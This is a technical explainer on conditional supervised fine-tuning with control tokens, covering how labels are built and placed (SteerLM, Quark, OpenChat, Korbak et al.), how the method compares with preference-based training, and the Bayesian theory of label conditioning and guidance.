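# Conditional supervised fine-tuning with control tokens

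## What conditioning on a labelled prefix means

Conditional supervised fine-tuning trains one language model to give several kinds of response and switch between them on request. Each training example has a label that records a property of the response, such as being formal or scoring 0 for toxicity. The developer adds the label to the text the model reads before the response, as a special token or short string called a control token. After training, a user or developer chooses the kind of response they want by supplying its control token. This choice is called the setting.

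Closely related methods have other names. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term conditional training for a version in which the labels are present from the start of pretraining, and *HelpSteer* (2023) uses attribute-conditioned supervised fine-tuning for one in which the labels are scores from 0 to 4. The usual alternative is preference-based training, which makes a model more likely to produce the responses that people rate highly. This generally yields one way of behaving, whereas labels keep several available, at least in principle. The main question about the method is how much control the labels give in practice and what drawbacks they bring.

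### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a good model asked for the capital of Australia puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some on Melbourne, Sydney and Darwin, so a random draw will sometimes pick a wrong city. A parameter called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token.

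Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with responses worth imitating. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and contractors wrote the example responses (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

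Both stages teach the model to imitate its training data, including how often each kind of text appears. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this can be a problem. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### An example with 700 casual and 300 formal replies

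Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 replies to customers, 700 casual and 300 formal, and the style has nothing to do with what the customer asked. Without labels, the model does best by starting a casual reply 70% of the time and a formal one 30% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual reply. For the choice of style alone, the loss averages 0.61 if the model splits 70/30 and 0.76 if it splits 90/10, so training pushes the model back towards the mix in the data.

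Real models come close to this. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, on 1,500 transcripts. Half of the answers opened with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob", and the fine-tuned model gave each name a probability near 0.5. The set-up is deliberately artificial, which makes the result easy to interpret. They also noticed that sampling at temperature zero magnifies small imbalances in such a mixture. The company's imbalance is larger, so at temperature zero nearly every customer would get a casual reply, and the 300 formal examples would have very little visible effect.

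Now the company writes "style: casual" or "style: formal" in front of each reply and trains again. The loss is the same as before, except that the model predicts each reply from the prompt and the label together. Every reply that follows "style: formal" is formal, so the best prediction after that label gives formal replies a probability close to 100%. The person who picks the label now chooses the style, which sampling previously determined at random.

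Labels also change what the model has to work out from the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Carried over to the two styles, their equation reads:

p(reply | prompt) = p(reply | prompt, casual) × p(casual | prompt) + p(reply | prompt, formal) × p(formal | prompt)

If slangy questions had tended to get casual replies in the training data, a slangy question would raise p(casual | prompt), and the customer's wording would in effect decide the style. When the input includes the label, the prediction uses only one of the two reply terms and no longer depends on p(casual | prompt). This is an idealisation, because a trained network may still give weight to the slang and too little to the label. Researchers therefore have to measure steerability, which is how much outputs change as requested when the setting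 changes.

The model still imitates the whole mix of replies under each label, no matter how much training it gets. If 60 of the 300 formal replies contain a factual mistake, an ideal imitator asked for a formal reply makes such mistakes 20% of the time, because the labels separate replies only by style. To request accurate replies, the company would also have to label the replies for accuracy.

### Control tokens and ordinary instructions

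A customer-service model could also be given the instruction "Reply formally." Whether this works depends on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which models pick up from very varied training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code on request and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such requests were rare in its fine-tuning data. A control token, by contrast, needs no prior meaning. The model learns what the string stands for from the replies that follow it in training, so "style: 7" would work as well as "style: formal".

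Control tokens are narrower than instructions. They can represent distinctions that are hard to put into words, such as a score of 3 rather than 2 or the style of a particular author, but only if the training labels recorded them. An instruction can describe any request, but how much the output will change is less certain. In practice the boundary between the two blurs, because many labels are ordinary words, such as "formal", whose meanings the model partly learned in pretraining. A string becomes a control token when training pairs it with matching responses.

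Comparisons between trained controls and plain prompting have had mixed results. *MATO* (2026) varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Stating the balance in an ordinary prompt gave good responses overall but an uneven spread of trade-offs, which suggests limited steerability. Three methods that involve training gave a smooth spread but generally lower scores. Only one of them, Rewards-in-Context, puts the balance in the prompt as a label would, so the comparison is indirect evidence about control tokens. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), learned tokens steered better than written instructions, and combining the two worked better still. However, the paper tested behaviours that a program can check, and it is less clear that the advantage would hold for something like tact.

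Control tokens, like instructions, normally sit in the same stream of text as everything the user writes. Castillo and colleagues argue that this shared channel lets a model mistake data for commands. Their design moves the labels into a separate input that the text cannot alter.

### Preference-based training

Preference-based training starts from comparisons. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings, over about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which scores a response as the contractors would. The language model then generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves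 away from that of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started from. Without the penalty, the model can start producing responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It takes pairs of chosen and rejected responses and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

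What this does to a mix of styles follows from the objective. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ideal result, in which β is the strength of the KL penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If 55% of raters prefer a formal reply and 45% a casual one, the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning such votes into rewards, gives the formal reply a reward about 0.20 higher. Starting from 30% formal replies, the ideal model gives 76% formal replies at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05, so a narrow majority among raters can produce nearly uniform output. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the same amplification of small reward gaps, and the Alice-and-Bob model shows an extreme form of it. Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters so that each answered questions carrying one tag and refused questions carrying the other. When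 they then rewarded correct answers on only one tag, the matching character's name went from appearing in about half of the responses to nearly all of them, and accuracy on the same questions under the other tag fell from 40% to zero.

The reward is also a single number. If it combines helpfulness with brevity, someone has to set their relative importance before training, and that compromise is then built into the model's weights. The compromise also reflects particular people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows those of their contractors and researchers. A developer who wants a different compromise normally has to train again. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) studied a two-goal version of DPO that trains a separate model for each choice of relative importance. They tried to cover the choices in between without further training, either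 by using the nearest model or by blending the two on either side. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched training directly at the desired balance.

An instruction can still move a preference-trained model, within limits. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism, and found that the models became worse at arguing for the other side as training went on, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training against a reward model, so the cause seems to be the one-sided training signal rather than the algorithm. That is some reason to keep both sides in the data under separate labels, although the experiment did not test labels.

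Training with a reward can also use control tokens. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward-trained system, MAESTRO, that draws a new set of priorities at each training step and puts them at the start of the prompt, so that one model covers many trade-offs. The fixed trade-off therefore comes from how developers usually do preference-based training, and they can avoid it by giving the model the priorities as an input.

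### Origins

Machine translation supplied an early version of the idea. English has one word for "you", whereas German distinguishes the familiar *du* from the polite *Sie*, and an English sentence often gives no clue which is right. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, used grammatical rules to label the German half of a corpus of film subtitles. The rules marked 1.09 million sentence pairs as informal and 0.48 million as polite, which happens to be almost exactly the 70/30 split of the example above. A token attached to the English sentence, the "side constraint", told the system which form to produce. On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the same trained system gave these translations:

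| Token supplied | Informal | Polite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,471 | 351 | 178 |
| Informal | 1,831 | 28 | 141 |
| Polite | 64 | 1,728 | 208 |

Without a token, the system produced about four informal translations for every polite one, a wider margin than in the training data, probably because it searched for the most likely translation instead of drawing one at random. It could translate without a token because Sennrich and colleagues had left about half of the training sentences unmarked. The tokens had strong but not complete control over politeness. For example, "You foolish boy" came out in the familiar form even under the polite token, because people rarely say it politely.

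CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, brought the technique to general text in 2019. Keskar and colleagues attached "control codes" during pretraining and took most of them from each text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Given the opening words "A knife", the model writes a frightening story under the horror code and a satisfied customer's product review under the reviews code.

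Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a similar idea. Its agents conventionally learn to predict or maximise reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed instead making the reward an input, in the form of a command to obtain a certain amount of reward within a certain time. The labels are assigned in hindsight, by treating whatever an agent did as a correct example of how to obtain the reward it received. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, implemented this and showed that agents could adjust their behaviour after training when the requested reward changed.

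Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, then did the same with the architecture of a language model. Their model reads a sequence of desired future rewards, situations and actions, and predicts the next action, with the desired reward "acting as a prompt for generation". In one small demonstration, they trained it only on random walks through a network of points. When asked for the highest possible reward, it produced shortest paths, although the training data contained no expert demonstrations. The hope for labelled text is much the same, that a model can learn from mediocre data and still produce good text on request. Korbak and colleagues noted the resemblance when they trained language models on text marked "good" and "bad". Whether requesting a high reward reliably produces one depends on how much luck contributed to the rewards in the data.

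## How the labelled training examples are written

Suppose a company has two replies to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Reply A is "Air scatters blue light more than red light. Blue light therefore reaches us from every part of the sky." Reply B is "The sky reflects the colour of the sea. Only an idiot would ask." Without labels, the company can either train on both replies, which produces a model that imitates both, or throw reply B away. Labels let it keep both, but it must then decide what to record about each reply, how to write the label, where to put it and which parts of the text the model should learn to predict.

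### Where the labels come from

People can rate the replies directly. For *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA started with Open Assistant, a public collection of about 48,800 conversations with human scores for 13 properties of each response. They kept seven: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They left out others, such as hate speech and personal information, because a developer would always want those switched off. But they did not filter the conversations, so the model can still learn to produce such content. The toxicity label probably separates most hate speech from the rest, but it is less clear that any of the seven labels would separate out a response containing a leaked phone number.

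Dong and colleagues estimate that collecting such ratings costs about a tenth as much as collecting preferences, because each response needs rating only once, whereas comparing four to nine responses in pairs takes 6 to 36 judgements. This probably overstates the saving, since InstructGPT's contractors ranked a whole set of responses together, which is much less work than judging every pair separately, and a SteerLM rater has to give several scores per response. A better argument for ratings is that they are absolute, so they stay usable as the model improves, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback often needs fresh comparisons of the improved model's responses.

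Most text has no human ratings, so developers often use a model to score it. Dong and colleagues trained an attribute prediction model on the Open Assistant scores and used it to label 348,600 conversations from Anthropic. They also replaced the human scores with the model's predictions, because some raters are stricter than others and some misread the instructions. This change improved the final system. The predictions average out these differences, but if the raters shared a bias, the prediction model would learn it and apply it to every conversation.

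Korbak and colleagues used automatic scorers throughout: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a program that checks Python code against the language's official style guide. An automatic scorer measures only the property it was built for. The toxicity classifier would flag "Only an idiot would ask" but not the sentence about the sea, which contains the factual mistake.

The easiest label to obtain is the source of the text. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 had written the responses in about 6,000 of them and GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had written the rest, so they labelled each conversation with the name of the model. As a check, they had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each model, and its own scored higher overall. GPT-4 may favour its own writing, a bias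 that Wang and colleagues consider elsewhere in the paper, but few people would dispute the ranking. The larger problem is that the label reflects only each model's average quality, so a poor GPT-4 response gets the same label as a good one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too simple.

A label can also record how a text ranks among others. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) sampled continuations of many prompts from the model they were training and scored them with a reward function. They then ranked the continuations by score, divided them into equal groups called quantiles, and used each continuation's group as its label. Equal groups guarantee that every label has the same number of examples, which a fixed cut-off does not. However, the meaning of a label drifts because each training round adds new samples to the pool, so a continuation that started in the top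 fifth may later drop into the second fifth.

SteerLM's last stage also trains the model on its own output. Dong and colleagues asked the model for responses of quality 9, scored the results with the attribute prediction model and trained again, using the predicted scores as labels. If the model was asked for a 9 and produced a 6, the new training example is labelled 6. Keeping the requested 9 would have taught the model to associate that label with mediocre responses. Schmidhuber proposed this kind of hindsight labelling for reinforcement learning, and Quark uses it in every round.

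### Turning a score into text

Korbak and colleagues reduced each score to one of two special tokens, "good" or "bad". They set the cut-off for toxicity at 0.00056, so a sentence counted as good only if the classifier was almost certain that it was harmless. For personal information and code style they set it at zero, so one detected email address or style violation made the segment bad.

Quark has one special token per quantile, and Lu and colleagues used five quantiles for toxicity and sentiment and eight for repetitive text. When they varied the number in the toxicity task, more quantiles gave less toxic output, because the top quantile was smaller and more selective and its token therefore stood for better text. The language also became slightly worse, because the model moved further from the original model.

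In SteerLM, Dong and colleagues wrote the labels as ordinary text. They converted each score from a 0-to-1 scale to a whole number from 0 to 9 and joined the results into a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". If raters gave reply A 0.89 for quality and reply B 0.22, the strings would begin "quality:8" and "quality:2". The model has already learned words like "humor" and the order of the numbers in pretraining, so it starts with more information about such a string than about a new special token.

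A detailed label allows more combinations than the data can cover. Seven properties with ten values each allow ten million different strings, and Dong and colleagues had about 400,000 conversations. A user can easily ask for a combination that never occurred in training, and the model then has to generalise from similar ones. When Dong and colleagues sampled new responses in the last stage of training, they avoided this problem by requesting only combinations that occurred in the data. NVIDIA's later versions use a coarser scale from 0 to 4. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0". NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for the same software, has nine properties on this scale, which still allows almost two million combinations.

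### Four record formats

All four systems put the label before the reply, but otherwise their formats differ. Suppose that GPT-3.5 wrote reply B, that toxicity is the property of interest to Korbak and colleagues and to Lu and colleagues, and that SteerLM uses only three properties. Reply B would then give these training records:

| Format | Parts of the record, in reading order | Parts that count in the loss |
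|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | good token, the prompt, good token, "The sky reflects the colour of the sea.", bad token, "Only an idiot would ask." | Everything, including the control tokens |
| Dong and colleagues (SteerLM) | the prompt, the assistant's name, a marker that opens the label, "quality:2,toxicity:6,humor:0", reply B | Reply B |
| Wang and colleagues (OpenChat) | the tag "GPT3 User", the prompt, a marker that ends the turn, the tag "GPT3 Assistant", reply B | Reply B, at a weight of 0.1 |
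| Lu and colleagues (Quark) | the token for the lowest quantile, the prompt, reply B | Reply B, plus a KL penalty |

The records for reply A have the same layout, but the control tokens become "good" throughout, "quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:0", the GPT4 tags and the token for the highest quantile. Korbak and colleagues trained on whole documents without dividing them into prompts and replies, so the question gets its own control token in their format.

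Their format is also the only one that can label the two sentences of reply B separately. Earlier work such as CTRL put one code at the start of a document, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better. A single label for a long document is bound to be wrong about some of it. However, a scorer that sees one short segment at a time can miss the context. For example, Korbak and colleagues mention that whether a line of Python breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it.

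Wang and colleagues tested three ways of placing the source label in conversations: in both speakers' tags at every turn, in only the assistant's tag at every turn, and once at the beginning ("Assistant is GPT4"). The two versions that repeated the label performed about equally well, and the single statement did much worse. They suggest that an opening instruction tends to have less effect on models as a conversation gets longer. The single statement also had different wording, so the test does not fully isolate position. Still, the result agrees with the one for sentences and lines, where labels also seem to work best close to the text they describe. Quark puts its token before the prompt, but it generates only one continuation per prompt, so the distance is unlikely to matter much.

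A standard language model processes each token using only the tokens to its left, so the label can affect how the model processes the prompt only if the label comes first, as in Quark. Putting the label after the prompt, as SteerLM does, lets a server process a long prompt once and then generate replies at several settings.

### Two models trained in opposite directions

SteerLM's attribute prediction model and its conditional model learn from the same three pieces of text. For reply B, the attribute prediction model reads the prompt and the reply, and training teaches it to write "quality:2,toxicity:6,humor:0". The conditional model reads the prompt and that string, and training teaches it to write the reply. Dong and colleagues simply swap the positions of the label and the reply in the record and move the loss to whichever comes last:

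- Attribute prediction model: minimise −log p(label | prompt, reply)
- Conditional model: minimise −log p(reply | prompt, label)

Both are ordinary next-token prediction, so the same training code works for both and neither needs reinforcement learning. The attribute prediction model generates its scores one after another, so its toxicity score can depend on the quality score it has just generated.

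The attribute prediction model does not have to write its labels as a string. In its tutorial, NVIDIA replaces it with a 13-billion-parameter model that outputs nine numbers directly, and uses that model to label the data for a 70-billion-parameter conditional model. Judging a reply may be easier than writing one. If so, a smaller model is good enough for the labelling, which then adds less compute to training.

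### Choosing which tokens the model learns to predict

By default, every token in a record adds to the loss, but developers usually mask some tokens by multiplying their loss by zero. The model still uses the masked tokens as context but is not trained to produce them. SteerLM masks everything except the assistant's replies, because an assistant doesn't need to learn to write users' questions or its own labels. NVIDIA's software does this with a single option called answer-only loss.

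Wang and colleagues give GPT-4's replies full weight and GPT-3.5's a weight of 0.1. GPT-3.5 wrote more than ten times as many of the conversations, so the two sources have roughly equal influence. The network uses the same parameters for both sources, so the weights make it give more of its capacity to the better one. With unlimited capacity, a model that reads the label would learn each source's replies separately, and the weights should make no difference because every reply from a given source has the same weight.

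Quark adds a KL penalty, with the original pretrained model as the reference. The original model does not see the quantile token, so the penalty pulls the output under every label towards what that model would write. This helps keep the language fluent, but a stronger penalty also leaves the output slightly more toxic.

Korbak and colleagues do not mask the control tokens, so their model also learns to write them. After each sentence, it predicts from the text so far whether the next one will be good or bad. A model that starts with a good token could therefore write a bad token after the first sentence and continue with something offensive. To prevent this in the toxicity and personal-information tasks, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both control tokens to zero during generation. For Python code, they usually blocked only the bad token, so the model could still write a good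 token before every new line. They deleted these tokens from the finished code.

Blocking both tokens means that only the first sentence directly follows a good token, and every later sentence has no control token in front of it. The model had seen some sentences like this in training, since Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% unlabelled. They did this to bring the model's predictions slightly closer to those of GPT-3, their measure of general ability, and it caused a negligible increase in unwanted content. They guess that it helps because plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled text. How many examples to leave unlabelled depends largely on how often people will use the model without a setting. Sennrich and colleagues wanted their model to work that way, so they left out far more labels.

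### Adding new tokens to a pretrained model

A network represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns in training. When labels are present from the start of pretraining, the network learns the control tokens' embeddings along with all the others. In fine-tuning, the developer has to add new embeddings to an already pretrained model, and arbitrary starting values could disturb its predictions.

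In their fine-tuning experiments, Korbak and colleagues started both new embeddings at the average of the existing ones and added a little random noise (0.01). The average keeps the new tokens within the range of values the network already handles, and the noise makes the two slightly different from each other. Even so, the model became noticeably worse, both in general ability and in avoiding unwanted content, for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. Many fine-tuning data sets contain less text than that. The model had only 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it is unclear from this experiment whether larger models recover sooner.

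SteerLM largely avoids the difficulty because its labels are ordinary text, and the marker that opens them is one of the special tokens already in the base model's vocabulary. OpenChat's source names are also ordinary text, but Wang and colleagues added a special token to mark the end of each turn. They did not reuse the model's existing end-of-text token because it had already acquired a meaning in pretraining.

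### Asking for a setting

To get an answer like reply A from the SteerLM version of the model, the company supplies the question, the assistant's name, the label marker and "quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0". The model then writes the reply. The company asks for a 9 although reply A got an 8, because the requested score doesn't have to match the score of any particular example. In their main tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other five properties to 0. The other systems work the same way. OpenChat always uses the GPT4 tags, Quark uses the token for the highest quantile, and Korbak and colleagues' model uses a good token at the start.

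A prompt has to match the training format closely, which is easy to get wrong. In the SteerLM paper, one marker opens the system message and the user's turns, and another opens the assistant's. In the tutorial, the system message has its own marker, and the user and the assistant share one. A prompt in the paper's format would therefore differ from the training examples of a model trained on the tutorial's format. The tutorial's code reduces the risk of a mismatch by building the label string automatically, with the properties in a fixed order. It also stops generating when the model produces the marker that opens a new turn, since the model might otherwise write the user's next message.

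Longer conversations need a label for each reply. If the user then asks why sunsets are red, the SteerLM record has a second label string just before the second reply, and both replies count in the loss. The two labels can differ, so the training data can include conversations in which a poor reply comes before a good one. This should help the model respond to a change of setting partway through a conversation, although its earlier replies remain in the context and may influence it. At inference, the software has to insert the setting again before every reply.

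A developer may also want to prevent users from choosing some settings. Lu and colleagues point out that each of Quark's labels depends on a single embedding, so a developer can erase the embeddings for the most toxic quantiles before releasing the model. They expect this to reduce unwanted output but not to rule it out. SteerLM's labels can't be erased this way, because "toxicity:9" consists of characters that the model needs for other purposes. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some of the properties unless they have an acceptable reason for wanting the rest. That works when the developer runs the model and the software fills in the label, but anyone who downloads the model can write the whole label themselves.

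## Theory: what a label-conditioned model learns and where it can fail

With unlimited data and a large enough network, a model trained on labelled replies would learn exactly how often each reply follows each combination of prompt and label. We can use those frequencies to calculate how a label setting should affect the output, and compare that with the ideal result of preference-based training. The calculation also identifies settings whose effect the data don't determine, and a few that lead to bad decisions.

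### The target of training

Write x for the prompt, y for the reply and a for the label. The frequencies that an ideal model learns are then P(y | a, x), and Bayes' rule breaks them down:

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) ÷ P(a | x)

P(y | x) is the frequency of reply y to prompt x regardless of label, and P(a | x, y) is the chance that this reply gets label a. P(a | x) is the share of all replies to the prompt that have label a. Because P(a | x) is the same for every reply, the formula often appears without it, as P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x).

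Suppose the data contain three answers to a question: a vague one 60% of the time, a brief one 30% and a full one 10%. Raters disagree about them, labeling the vague answer good in 10% of cases, the brief one in 50% and the full one in 90%. Multiplying each answer's frequency by its rate of good labels gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09. Dividing these by their total, 0.30, gives each answer's share of the good labels: 20%, 50% and 30%. A model asked for a good answer will therefore give the brief one most often. The full answer is more likely to be labeled good, but the brief one is three times as common in the data.

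A rater would call 54% of these answers good, compared with 30% without the label. The label only records that one rater approved, so even a perfectly trained model wouldn't reach 100% unless all raters agreed about every answer.

Because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that a label can make an answer at most 1 ÷ P(a | x) times as common as it was in the data, which is 3.3 times here. A label given to only one reply in a hundred could make an answer up to 100 times as common. This fits Quark's finding that toxicity was lower with more quantiles.

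SteerLM's two models correspond to the two sides of the formula. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that multiplying the attribute prediction model's P(a | x, y) by an ordinary language model's P(y | x) gives the ideal conditional model. Fine-tuning on labelled replies reaches that ideal only if the data match the frequencies these two models predict, so their SteerLM 2.0 trains towards the product directly.

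### Conditioning compared with reward maximisation

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat reward maximisation with a KL penalty of strength β as updating the reference model in the light of evidence from the reward. With the symbols above, the ideal result that Rafailov and colleagues derived becomes

P(y | x) × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

where r is the reply's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. It rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and this distribution. The first term is a constant and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective is highest when the two distributions are identical.

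If the reward is log P(a | x, y) and β is 1, then exp(r ÷ β) is P(a | x, y), and the formula becomes the Bayes target. Conditioning on a label is therefore the same as maximising this reward with β = 1, as long as both methods start from the same P(y | x). They often don't, because preference-based training takes P(y | x) from the reference model, while conditional fine-tuning takes it from whoever wrote the replies.

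Developers normally use a score as the reward rather than the logarithm of a probability, and they choose a much smaller β. For PPO, for example, the HelpSteer2 team used 0.003. The table applies both methods to the three answers, with the chance of a good label as the reward:

| Method | Vague | Brief | Full | Answers a rater would call good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, no label | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 30% |
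| Conditioning on "good" | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 54% |
| Reward maximisation, β = 1 | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.175 | 38% |
| Reward maximisation, β = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 88% |

At β = 0.1, reward maximisation produces far more answers that raters like than conditioning does, but nearly all of them are the same. At β = 1, it is weaker than conditioning. The methods therefore differ mainly in how strongly they shift the model towards answers that raters like. A developer who maximises a reward can choose that strength by setting β, while in plain conditioning the labels determine it.

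One measure of diversity is the number of equally likely answers that would be as unpredictable as the model's output. The training data score 2.5 on this measure, conditioning scores 2.8, and reward maximisation at β = 0.1 scores 1.2. Conditioning makes the mix more even here because it takes probability from the most common answer. If the most common answer were also the best, conditioning would make the mix less even.

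A fall in diversity can be harmless. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that output can become more predictable simply because wrong answers have disappeared, while the correct ones remain as varied as before. If the full answer stands for a thousand different explanations with equal rewards, the ideal result of both methods keeps them in their original proportions. Without a KL penalty, reward maximisation gives no incentive to preserve them. Korbak and colleagues show that its ideal result puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses training itself and finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

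Real networks only approximate these targets, and the two methods tend to produce different errors. Supervised training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to any reply in the data, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability across all of those replies and may also write some that resemble none of them closely. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty mainly penalises replies that are rare in the target, so a model can do fairly well by producing one common kind and neglecting the rest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes much of the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to this. Supervised training would avoid the problem but needs samples from the target, which are usually unavailable. They are available in conditional fine-tuning, because every reply labelled good is a sample from the target for "good".

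The formula for reward maximisation also describes the result of a training process that developers may never complete. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early.

Wang and colleagues derived OpenChat's training from a KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective, but the method still only imitates its data. The reference model is also conditioned on the source label, and the reward depends only on the source. The reward is therefore constant for a given label and cancels out, so the ideal model is the same as one simply conditioned on the source.

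### Making a setting stronger

Plain conditioning may improve the success rate very little. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, each chosen equally often in the data. After conditioning on success, the model chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. That is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option, even though enough data would make it obvious which option is better.

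For a single decision, Russo proves that the relative gain equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their average. For the three answers this is 0.072 ÷ 0.09, or 0.8, which matches the rise from 30% to 54%. Conditioning therefore works best when the data mix clearly better and clearly worse replies. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate.

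Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, can make a setting stronger without further training. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. At each token the model runs once with the condition and once without it. The program takes the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds the result to the log-probabilities from the run without the condition. At γ = 0 the condition has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is ordinary conditioning, and higher values exaggerate it. For a label, the output approximates

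P(y | x) × P(a | x, y)^γ

This matches the ideal result of KL-penalised training with log P(a | x, y) as the reward and β = 1 ÷ γ, so raising γ has much the same effect as retraining with a weaker penalty. For the three answers, γ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50. At γ = 6, the full answer reaches 0.92 and raters would call 87% of answers good, which is almost exactly what reward maximisation gives at β = 0.1. The match is looser with real text because the program adjusts probabilities one token at a time rather than for whole replies.

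Guidance nearly doubles the computation needed to write a reply. It also requires the model to make sensible predictions without a label, which is another reason to leave some training examples unlabelled.

Sanchez and colleagues used ordinary prompts as the condition, so their results are only indirect evidence about control tokens. With γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% at predicting the last word of a passage but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, mild guidance raised accuracy, while strong guidance lowered it even though more responses ended in a valid answer format. Exaggerating a condition seems to improve the form of an answer more reliably than its content. For agents that choose actions, however, *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) proves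 that, under certain conditions, this kind of guidance gives an average return at least as high as the original agent's.

A developer can also strengthen a label's effect by repeating the training. In each round, the model generates replies under the label "good", the developer has them rated, and the model trains on those rated "good" again. Brun and Sun (2026) analyse an ideal version of this process in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. For a single decision, k rounds give P(y | x) multiplied by the success rate to the power k, the same result as guidance at γ = k. The process converges on the best option that the starting model has any chance of choosing. For the three answers, their theorem guarantees a success rate within five percentage points of the maximum after nine rounds, and a direct calculation shows that six are enough. Quark's repeated rounds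 resemble this process, although its KL penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model.

### How much the label adds to the context

All of these calculations assume that the model uses its label. Castillo and colleagues prove when doing so can reduce the training loss. Let C be the context, Y the text that follows and F the label. If the model ignores the label, its average loss cannot fall below H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the text given the context. Using the label can lower this limit to H(Y | C, F). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C), which measures how much information the label adds about the text beyond what the context provides. They state the result for pretraining with a separate input for labels, but the mathematics is the same for a control token in the prompt.

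In the example of the company with 700 casual and 300 formal replies, the choice of style contributed 0.61 to the loss of a model without labels when style was unrelated to the question. A label removes all of that loss. If 95% of the replies to slangy questions are casual, a label can reduce the loss on those questions by only 0.20, because the model can usually predict the style from the question. If all of them are casual, the label doesn't reduce the loss at all, so training doesn't teach the model to use it on those questions.

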